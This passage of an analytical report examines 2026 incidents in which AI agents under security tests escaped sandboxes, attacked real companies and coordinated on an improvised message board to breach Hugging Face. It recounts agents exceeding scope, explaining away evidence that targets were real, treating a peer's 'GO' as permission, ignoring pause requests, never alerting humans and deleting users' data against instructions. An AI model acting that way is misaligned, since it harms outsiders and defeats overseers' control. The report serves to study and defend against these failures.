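Resampling has its own weaknesses. A Claude model simulates the outside systems, and its replies may be unrealistic. The transcript also contains the agent's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. Anthropic suspects that this happened in the real incidents too, and the fading effect of the scope reminder supports that.

Anthropic was less confident in its interpretability work, an attempt to read a model's internal activity directly. One tool turns this activity into short written descriptions. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. But the tool can produce false descriptions. Some described the model as "building a justification for continuing", which may only reflect the text it was writing at that moment. The descriptions are weak evidence that the model had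 doubts it did not write down, and the case for misalignment does not depend on them.

### The same pattern in a separate incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, examined Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that an agent receives when its transcript grows too long, adding up to 16 clarifications, such as that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

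Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on how the question is worded. When models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the underlying problem motivated reasoning. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, models took the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human developers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All 15 arguments also favoured continuing, whereas ordinary carelessness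 should produce some errors in the other direction. This one-sidedness is a little weaker as evidence than it seems, because people who know the right answer may more easily notice bad arguments for the wrong one.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents as mainly operational for two reasons. Its prompts had ruled out internet access, so it seemed arguably reasonable for the models to treat whatever they found as simulated, and its most recent model had stopped by itself.

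On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and recklessness as likely causes alongside the operational failure. The September assessment went further and undermined both of the arguments made in July, because Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had explained away, and the research model usually did not stop. Anthropic still believes that a properly sealed test environment would have prevented the incidents, so the operational diagnosis was incomplete rather than wrong.

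The July account relied on the model's stated belief, which is weak evidence because a model writes its reasoning and chooses its actions through the same process. Training that rewards finished tasks may favour reasoning that makes finishing seem acceptable, whether or not the reasoning is true. Järviniemi and colleagues propose this explanation for Mythos 5, but they lack the training data to test it. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

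A better test of a stated belief is whether changing it changes what the model does. By that test, the research model's statements were informative. It always backed off when it stated in its reasoning that the target was real, and never did when it stated that everything was simulated. Mythos 5's statements were much less informative, because they changed with the evidence while its actions stayed the same.

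Anthropic assessed its own models and relied on AI graders whose work it could check only in part. METR has signed an agreement to investigate the same incidents with access to transcripts and staff. A separate October review by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was based solely on an earlier company report. The AISI study is the best outside support so far. The researchers shared findings with Anthropic as they worked, but they ran their own experiments on a different incident and reached much the same diagnosis.

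### What the re-enactments found

Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag exercises to see how common the behaviour was. The only solution to each exercise lay outside the stated scope, and an AI auditor simulated the internet and everyone on it. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

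Another set of scenarios involved ordinary software and data work that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Nobody had told these agents to attack anything, so the results suggest that the problem also occurs outside security tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 scenarios and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was much worse than its successors, but Anthropic's rate for Opus 5 was 31%, compared with 1% in this test. The rates differ partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, so a single percentage means little without details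 of the test that produced it.

Neither set of figures can predict how often an agent would do this in real use. Anthropic's auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) of AISI's original test, which used the real internet. That is well below 82%, though the task and the measure were different.

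A more basic difficulty is that a model that says its test environment is a simulation is correct. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, the model treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Such a model might behave better on the real internet, in which case the test overstates the danger. A test can also understate the danger if a model realises that its alignment is being tested and behaves well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, but the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

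They nevertheless recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real people. An agent that allows itself to do more in a simulation is safe only if it can reliably tell when it is in one.

### Stating the scope as an instruction

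The easiest safeguard is to tell the agent what it may and may not do. Anthropic now asks outside testers to list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody leaves a connection open. The claim "You do not have internet access" turned out to be false, which gave the models a reason to think that whatever they reached was simulated.

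This would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, which stayed off the company's site entirely once the operator's note prohibited access. It would have been less reliable with Mythos 5. The reminder lost more than half its effect in three turns, and a statement at the top of a prompt may come more than a thousand turns before it matters. Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario also stated the scope, but Mythos 5 still did severe harm in most runs.

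An operator could have the software repeat the scope to the agent during a run, particularly before the agent contacts a new system. Anthropic's reminder experiment supports this, but it covered only a few turns, and no one has published a test over a full run. The scope should also identify each target by more than a company's name, since a shared name misled Opus 4.7.

### Training without a known root cause

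Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models, most often as an argument that the tests would not check for a violation. Training did not eliminate this reasoning, but the rates did not rise during training either, so the company concluded that training was not directly encouraging it.

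In a small group of faulty training tasks, models operated mock websites and the intended solution was unavailable. The models sometimes guessed passwords or used a colleague's payment card, reasoning that this was acceptable in a simulation. Only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes involved reasoning like this. The websites were in fact fake, but Anthropic suggests that models which practise mostly in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

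The best evidence that training can help comes from exercises that reward a model only for accepting that a legitimate obstacle has made its task impossible. Anthropic trained versions of Mythos 5 with and without a few of these exercises. It released the one without them, partly because employees found it much more usable and there were weak signs that the exercises made models lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained it further with a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2. The released model scored 4.1 and the retrained model scored 2.8.

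Because both models came from the same checkpoint, this is fairly good evidence that the extra training reduced biased reasoning in simulations. It is weaker evidence that the training reduced harmful conduct, because Opus 4.6 was among the models with the most biased reasoning on this scale but took severely harmful actions in only 21% of the capture-the-flag runs, far fewer than Mythos 5. Much of the recklessness could therefore remain even if a developer lowered the bias score.

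Faulty training tasks are another plausible cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models could cheat in. That model attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did. This shows that faulty tasks can produce similar behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. They are worth repairing anyway. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems.

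Because the tendency has no single cause, a developer has to reduce it in several ways and cannot be sure that the result will hold in unfamiliar situations. Any system that an agent could seriously damage should therefore have protections besides the agent's training.

Opus 4.7's mistake suggests a more specific exercise, in which training could reward an agent for asking, without being prompted, who gave it permission before it acts on an unfamiliar system. The model questioned who owned its target, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of re-runs, but it answered correctly when someone asked who had granted that permission. Anthropic is expanding its training on when to persist and when to be cautious, but it has not published results on training agents to check their authorisation habitually.

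### Testing for these failures before release

Anthropic's pre-release checks did not warn it about any of this. It had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Anthropic has now made all of its re-enactments a standard part of its pre-release tests. They clearly separate Mythos 5 from later models, but Anthropic designed them with the incidents in mind. The next failure may arise under conditions that nobody has thought to simulate.

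The experiments suggest that such tests should vary evidence that a target is real separately from evidence that the agent has permission, because Opus 4.7 responded to only one of the two. Testers should also score what a model does over a long run, since several models gave the right answer about harm but attacked anyway.

Testers should also record why an agent held back. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 scenarios, but the reasons it gave were mainly practical, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable model that reasoned as GPT-5.5 did might well attempt the attack.

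## Separate agents that begin to work together

An agent's judgement of its scope can also shift when it meets other agents. OpenAI meant the agents in its July test to work alone, but many of them found each other, and some joined an attack that they had recognised as out of scope.

### How the agents found each other

OpenAI's agents used the same internal package service, and until July many of them shared a login to it. OpenAI found that the agents could leave files there for each other without exploiting any flaw. The first message, on 12 May, was a request for a protein database file. The next day, other agents found similar notes, and over time they added their own.

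On 4 July the service failed because the agents were using it so heavily. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days and removed the shared login from new runs. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages, although the people leading the response did not yet know that the message board existed. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages again, this time in folder names. METR, in its investigation with Redwood Research, found that there were soon two boards, because the agent that started the main one that night did not know about the other.

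Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the intrusion into Hugging Face. METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. This percentage is probably a better measure of the board's influence than 700 out of 1,200, since some of the 1,200 had stopped running before the attack.

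OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and it suspects that this behaviour spread to settings where the tool was switched off. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but testing it would require a similar model without the multi-agent training.

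### Division of labour, authority and sacrifice

The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

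The agents also invented rules for sharing resources, such as naming an owner, calling a hold or allowing a veto, but these worked unevenly. One agent whose teammate had gone quiet announced a countdown and waited for objections before taking over the teammate's job. Another gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier step, then went ahead.

METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent could not have reached alone. But during the period METR studied, the group did not achieve its main aim, which was to find a general way to fool the grader. METR also could not tell how much of the coordination was useful. Although OpenAI found agents blocking each other's work and ignoring requests to pause, the group still got into Hugging Face.

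Agents often treated messages from peers as permission. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it recognised that this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived!" Neither agent had authority to approve the attack.

On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. A signature shows which agent sent a message, but not that anyone at OpenAI approved it.

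Only some of the agents joined the attack because their peers told them to. METR roughly labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined. Those motives included a direct assignment or a division of labour for 25 agents, and a wish to help their peers or the group for 21. Most of the others seem to have read about an opportunity and taken it.

Some agents also risked their own tasks for the group. In one early case, an agent agreed to try something that might permanently crash its environment. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, and other agents warned each other not to repeat the test. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they believed seeing a flag obtained by cheating had already disqualified them. One with a very large budget left reasoned that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero" and agreed to end its run early.

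This generosity had limits. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments decided its own version was too risky for its task and cancelled it minutes before submitting. But developers cannot count on an agent's interest in its own score to restrain it, especially once the agent believes it can no longer succeed at its task.

### Agents that refused or objected

Some agents refused to take part. One saw others gaining control of Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another identified a peer's uploads as malicious and stayed away. Others joined but set limits. One avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risks but kept using stolen credentials. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive actions to stop a transfer of private data, so an agent that objects to what others are doing may also exceed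 its own scope.

The clearest case of an objection changing what other agents did began when an agent found email credentials in the Modal application that the group was using. It considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. The objecting agent apparently opposed approaching a real person under false pretences but not breaking into a company, since, judging by its handle, it was the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the group.

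It is hard to say how rare refusals were. Fewer than 10% of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with other work. METR reports that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did, but its check on whether agents understood that they were out of bounds covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The transcripts also came from agents connected with the board or the intrusion, so they are weak evidence about the tens of thousands that never found the board.

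Almost none of the agents considered telling a human. Some took their concerns to the board instead, including one that saw a private key in a log and called for urgent containment. Objections therefore stayed among the agents, where a peer could easily override them.

None of the roughly 1,300 agents whose transcripts METR read alerted anyone. In principle, a large group should make a report more likely, since only one agent has to raise the alarm. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none would was about two in a million. The agents must therefore have had almost no tendency to report, and running more copies of the same model would hardly have helped. OpenAI's plan of action gives staff and monitors better ways to raise an alarm, but it does not describe one for agents. A simple reporting tool would be easy to add, although agents would probably need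 training to use it.

### Notes left for later agents

Agents can cooperate without running at the same time. In AISI's test, one agent left notes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents used them. The first agent offered to work with others on the same challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts and files.

The case AISI describes was much smaller than OpenAI's. It involved a few of 122 runs, and AISI reports nothing like the assignments and vetoes on OpenAI's board. But the agents met on the public internet, so they didn't need a shared internal service. Other OpenAI agents used wiki sites in the same way to swap tips.

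Such notes also distort the test. If a later agent uses an earlier agent's work, its result no longer measures what it can do alone, and the two runs are not independent evidence. Before starting each new run, testers should therefore remove anything earlier agents have posted. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left, but only after the incident.

### Why the number of agents matters

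Small risks add up even among isolated agents. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of escaping its sandbox, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%.

That figure no longer holds once the agents share findings, because they can combine partial discoveries that would be useless separately.

For example, suppose an escape requires three discoveries and an agent has a 10% chance of making each one. Working alone, it makes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is again 0.1%. But if n agents pool everything they learn, the group only needs somebody to make each discovery. The chance that at least one of them makes a particular discovery is 1 − 0.9^n, so the chance that the group makes all three is (1 − 0.9^n)^3.

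| Number of agents | Chance that at least one escapes, if isolated | Chance that the group finds a way out, if sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 27.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 98.5% |
| 1,200 | 69.9% | Almost 100% |

In this example, ten agents that share information are about as risky as 320 that do not. The probabilities are invented. Real agents also miss messages and repeat each other's mistakes, so they would gain less from sharing than the table suggests. Sharing should still raise the risk whenever an escape takes several steps that different agents can find.

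Sharing also makes an escape much worse. Early on 11 July, one agent worked out how to read files from a Hugging Face server. Another reproduced the method and posted it, and the proportion of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. If the agents had been isolated, only one would have gained access instead of hundreds. A developer that tests agents one at a time before a large run would miss both effects.

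### Keeping agents apart

The most reliable safeguard is probably to give agents nowhere to leave messages for each other, because it does not depend on their intentions. It has to cover every shared place they can write to. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared login and blocked the known weaknesses, but this delayed the agents by less than a day once testing resumed, because they could still write to a common service.

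Making a shared service read-only may not be enough to keep agents from working together. Agents first noticed each other through the service's record of the packages others had fetched, which nobody had written as a message. A safer design would give each run its own copy of the service, or at least hide each agent's requests from the others. If a task needs teamwork, the operator can provide an official channel and read the messages sent through it.

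While containing the incident, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, and it later removed the package service from that research environment. Its new design runs untrusted code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation, and it isolates, restricts or replaces the services that agents share. OpenAI was still introducing these measures in August and has not published a test of whether agents can still find each other. The case for separation therefore rests on how the agents found each other and on the failure of the weaker fix.

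Separating agents inside a developer's network does not prevent them from making contact on outside websites. AISI is building finer controls on internet access into its cyber ranges, and these controls will need to restrict posting as well as browsing. AISI has announced this change but has not reported results.

### Training agents to distrust peers

OpenAI is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original permissions when peers try to persuade them otherwise. This training directly addresses the "GO" message, but OpenAI has not yet published results. It would probably do less about agents that joined on their own initiative, and METR's labels suggest that most of them did.

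The training also has to keep agents useful as teammates. They should accept information from a peer while recognising that the peer cannot widen their scope. An operator can make this easier by sending approvals through a channel that agents can read but not write to, where they can check any claimed authorisation.

The closest thing to a test examined instructions rather than training. OpenAI created an evaluation after the incident and found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. However, OpenAI does not say whether the agents in this evaluation faced pressure from peers, and good behaviour by an agent working alone is weak evidence of how it would behave among hundreds that are already attacking.

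### Stopping the whole group

When agents share findings, stopping only the one that overstepped leaves the others with what it discovered. The alternative is to halt every run in the test as soon as one agent breaks out or contacts another without permission. AISI did this in a real incident, ending all its runs and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert.

A stop that fast could have made a great difference at OpenAI, because the first message on the main board came about nine hours before agents took control of the Modal application and more than two days before they first read files from Hugging Face's servers. But someone would have had to notice the message and treat it as a reason to stop. On 27 June, responders had traced suspicious activity to agents using the package service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

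When activity triggers one of its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause that activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is still developing tools to halt tests by workload, type of agent or task, and a way to end runs automatically when nobody responds. The only evidence OpenAI offers for the pause rule is retrospective. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

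A group-wide stop will also produce more false alarms. If a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each agent, a test with 1,200 agents has a 70% chance of at least one false stop. Developers will use such a stop more readily if they can pause and resume runs without losing work.

Stopping only some of the agents is a poor substitute for stopping all of them. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. The 11 agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by then. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still took more credentials and downloaded private code.

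Later agents can also use a group's findings after its members have stopped running. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. To stop a group fully, operators therefore have to clear the shared storage and cancel any stolen credentials before new runs begin.

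## Missing barriers between agents and real systems

An agent that is stuck, reckless or following its peers can harm an outsider only if it can reach a real system. Bouke audited 22 incident reports and found that in 20 of them the environment had let an out-of-scope action take effect. This suggests that a working barrier would have changed the outcome in nearly all of these incidents, whatever had gone wrong with the agent. The count doesn't measure how often barriers fail, because organisations have little reason to publish an attempt that a barrier blocked.

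### How the boundaries failed

OpenAI thought its test was isolated. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the internal package service that downloaded their software did, so the isolation depended on that service being secure. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand without finding the flaws that agents later used.

The service that OpenAI rebuilt in early July stopped agents only briefly. OpenAI logged three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through it on 6 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents got through by exploiting a different flaw. Blocking the routes that agents have already found does little if the service still has a connection they are not supposed to use.

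In Anthropic's case, the intended boundary was never in place. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, over whether the exercises had internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that its staff normally check that a fictional company name does not match a real one, but missed a little-known website. The agents' instructions for that exercise included the simulated target's internal addresses, so Irregular already had the list it needed to block everything else.

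The same fault affected OpenAI's models. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. Agents from four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) got out of Irregular's exercises.

Irregular says the problem came from a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. The name clash may have affected only one scenario, but the open connection affected at least three.

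Irregular also says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. That helps explain why nobody noticed. But if the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a developer that ran 5,000 simulations before a release would still have about a 39% chance of at least one incident.

AISI deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the simulated networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

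| Test | Intended boundary | What was missing | What would probably have held |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | No internet; software only through an internal service | Separation between that service and the internet | Software copied in advance to a service with no outside connection |
| Irregular's exercises | No internet | A closed connection | An automatic connection test that stops the run from starting |
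| AISI's cyber ranges | Attacks only on simulated networks | A technical limit on what agents did online | A short list of approved sites, reviewed for each new model |

### Why the tests had fewer safeguards than public products

All three organisations had switched off the classifiers to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's tests also lacked the system prompt and harness used in its public products. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions, including one to stay within bounds, and the harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. Anthropic's models still had their safety training.

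Classifiers can interfere with a test by hiding the ability that testers want to measure, but a firewall around a simulated network hides very little unless the exercise needs something from outside. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked its three main incidents. During the tests, very little separated the agents from a real company once the connection was open.

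### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI measured how often a model compromised out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. It compared the short, generic prompts it uses for research models with its production system prompt and harness. In preliminary experiments, it found that the production set-up could cut this behaviour to less than 1% of its previous rate.

This is a very large effect for a change that leaves the model untouched. But OpenAI reports only the ratio, not the two rates, and the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If 50% of agents attack infrastructure under the research prompt, a hundredfold reduction leaves 0.5%, and in a test with 1,000 independent agents, at least one would almost certainly attack. If the starting rate is 1%, the same reduction leaves about a 10% chance that at least one of the 1,000 attacks.

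OpenAI says only that the rate "can drop" this much, which may describe the best result rather than the typical one. It credits the ChatGPT harness in one passage of its report and Codex, its coding product, in another. Because the prompt and the harness changed together, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

The result is a good reason to use production instructions in any internal work that does not need a bare model, but not to relax the sandbox. In Bouke's formula, e = a·b, instructions mainly lower a, the chance that an agent attempts something out of scope. They do not block the attempts that still occur. Capability tests will still need some runs without the production prompt, since an attacker who obtained the model could leave it out.

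### When an agent loses sight of its limits

Barriers and instructions can also fail together. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 1,800 runs at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Five models worked on tasks such as sorting email, moving data and handling refunds. All the tools were simulated, and the models always had an approved way to finish the task.

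The main experiment, with 1,200 runs, varied three conditions independently:

- **Pressure:** whether the task was urgent.
- **Visible limits:** whether the agent could still see what its operator had prohibited. To remove the limits, the software replaced the agent's history with a summary that kept the task and the progress made but left out the prohibitions.
- **Opportunity:** whether the software would let the agent carry out a prohibited action.

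Ying and colleagues tried all eight combinations on six kinds of task, five times with each model. They counted an unauthorised action as a violation only if it had an external effect in the simulation, so they excluded bad intentions and blocked attempts. The results below combine the runs with and without pressure.

| Limits visible? | Prohibited action possible? | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
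| Yes | No | 0 of 300 |
| No | No | 0 of 300 |
| Yes | Yes | 28 of 300 (9.3%) |
| No | Yes | 165 of 300 (55%) |

The two zeros follow from the design, because a run could not count as a violation if no prohibited action was possible. The last two rows are more useful to compare, and there hiding the limits made violations about six times as common. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the limits were hidden and the action was possible. One of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

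Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of task that combined pressure, hidden limits and an opportunity to violate those limits. Violations occurred in 62% of 250 runs, ranging from 30% for the best model to 92% for the worst. There were none when they repeated the same tasks with the limits visible, and none in 100 runs where the software shortened the agent's history but kept the limits in the summary. The study's 87% violation rate when the summary omitted the limits comes from the four tasks with the highest rates, so it shouldn't be read as typical.

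The 28 violations with visible limits deserve more attention than they get in the study. Its published totals show that all 28 came from one task, in which the agent had to recover a research file and could reach an outside service that was off limits. Each model did this task 40 times, and the prohibited action was possible in 20 of those runs. Two models, from DeepSeek and MiniMax, committed violations in all 20, including the ten where they could see the limits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in eight of its ten runs with visible limits, and the other two models never did.

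This task is the closest of the six to the July incidents, in which agents also went to outside systems for something they needed. On this task, showing three of the five models their limits did little or nothing to protect the outside service. AISI's researchers saw a similar result with Mythos 5, which kept attacking an open-source project after they added 16 clarifications to its summary. Operators should keep an agent's limits in a part of the prompt that the software never shortens, as Ying and colleagues recommend, but they still need a barrier between the agent and anything it could seriously damage.

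### Ordinary use, where permission is the barrier

Outside security tests, people often give agents access to systems they could damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no further changes. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from customers' live ones.

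Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, described a similar failure in February 2026. She had asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. By her account, the agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software shortened the agent's history and lost her instruction to wait.

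Yue's explanation closely matches the condition with the most violations in the Tencent experiment, where the limits had disappeared and the prohibited action was still possible. Both accounts come mainly from the users' posts, although Replit confirmed the deletion. Neither case has been investigated as the July incidents were, so the exact cause is less certain. But in both cases, the user had told the agent not to do something that the software still allowed. Replit's separate databases address this directly, because an agent that misreads an instruction damages only a practice copy.

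### Denying internet access by default

Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run every cyber evaluation without internet access unless there is a specific reason to allow it. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and partners should verify this before each evaluation. The case for isolation is strong because the agents in all four of Anthropic's incidents used a connection that somebody had left open, though nobody has run a controlled comparison.

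Isolation would be harder to get right in a case like OpenAI's, where the sandbox was already supposed to be offline. OpenAI now prohibits both direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work, and uses independent firewalls that an agent should not be able to alter. If two independent barriers each have a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an agent can find, the chance that both do is 0.25%. If both depend on the same package service, one flaw may defeat both, and the chance stays close to 5%.

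Testers should also attack their own sandboxes before relying on them. Anthropic asks partners to have the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It recommends testing at length because even if a model fails to escape 100 times, its true success rate could still be around 3%, which would mean about 30 escapes in a test of 1,000 runs.

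The main drawback of isolation is that it makes tests less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, and an offline test may underestimate what they could do with the model. A developer might then release the model with protections that are too weak. The objection is serious, but Irregular doesn't give a figure for how much a model's performance falls without the internet. According to Semafor, which cites a person familiar with the matter, Irregular has since cut off internet access completely until it has a new way to contain the models.

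Testers have options between full isolation and open web access. They can download common tools in advance or let agents read stored copies of websites. A safe version has to block agents from sending data as well as limit what they can read. In May, OpenAI's agents used a supposedly controlled web service to create a repository on Hugging Face. An agent can affect the outside world even through a public form. According to a *New York Times* report that Willison (2026) quoted in October, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

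AISI is taking a middle course, with finer network controls and a requirement that staff justify internet access each time. Its own incident suggests that these restrictions need not reduce realism much. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unauthorised actions used real outside accounts and services, and neither action was necessary to complete the exercise.

### Limiting what an agent can do and undo

Least privilege, an old principle in computer security, means giving a person or program only the access that a task requires. It protects against an agent's mistakes, whatever their cause. An agent with read-only access to a live database can't delete it. OpenAI's shared package service broke this principle because agents that needed only to install software could also leave files and messages there.

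Someone must determine what access each task requires, though, and a limit that is too tight makes the task impossible, which can lead the agent to exceed its scope. The agent that could not open its Google Drive files in May had this problem. Operators should check that a task is still possible after restricting the agent's access, and give the agent a way to ask for more.

If an agent needs the power to change something important, the operator can make the change reversible. A mail program can hold deleted messages for 30 days, and a database can keep backups that the agent has no permission to erase. The evidence for this is from individual cases rather than experiments. Backups let Lemkin recover his data, and they would also help with records like those that Opus 4.7 deleted. They would not help with stolen credentials or copied user data, because nobody can reliably take back leaked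 information. For actions like these, requiring human approval beforehand is safer.

### Fictional targets and testing partners

Irregular plans to recheck its fictional company names before each run, because somebody can register a matching website at any time. Using names that nobody else can register is safer. Internet standards reserve a few endings, such as ".test", for this purpose. These endings look artificial, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so a tester that wants a realistic name can buy the matching address. Either method would have protected the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, but not the organisations that agents reached by other routes.

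The wider problem is that developers relied on a partner's set-up without checking it. Anthropic admits that it had depended mainly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In April it had begun a company-wide security effort, reassigned about 150 product engineers, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. This work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where agents had the fewest filters.

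Anthropic's new requirements for partners cover isolation, escape tests, solvable tasks, written scope and live monitoring. It has resumed outside testing under these rules and says it follows them itself. In August, OpenAI began a similar review of how it approves internet access and agrees on when a partner must stop. Neither company has published results showing that partners comply.

Time may be the hardest constraint. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which often involves thousands of simulations. A connection test adds minutes, but a long series of supervised escape attempts could use much of that time. Developers that want careful containment will probably have to give their partners more time before a release.

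### Human error or model behaviour

Some observers think these were human failures and that calling the AI "rogue" is misleading. Willison labels the cases "accidental cyberattacks". He found AISI's outcome "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had open internet access and no classifiers. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models offline during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* also reports that security specialists criticized how the companies designed their sandboxes.

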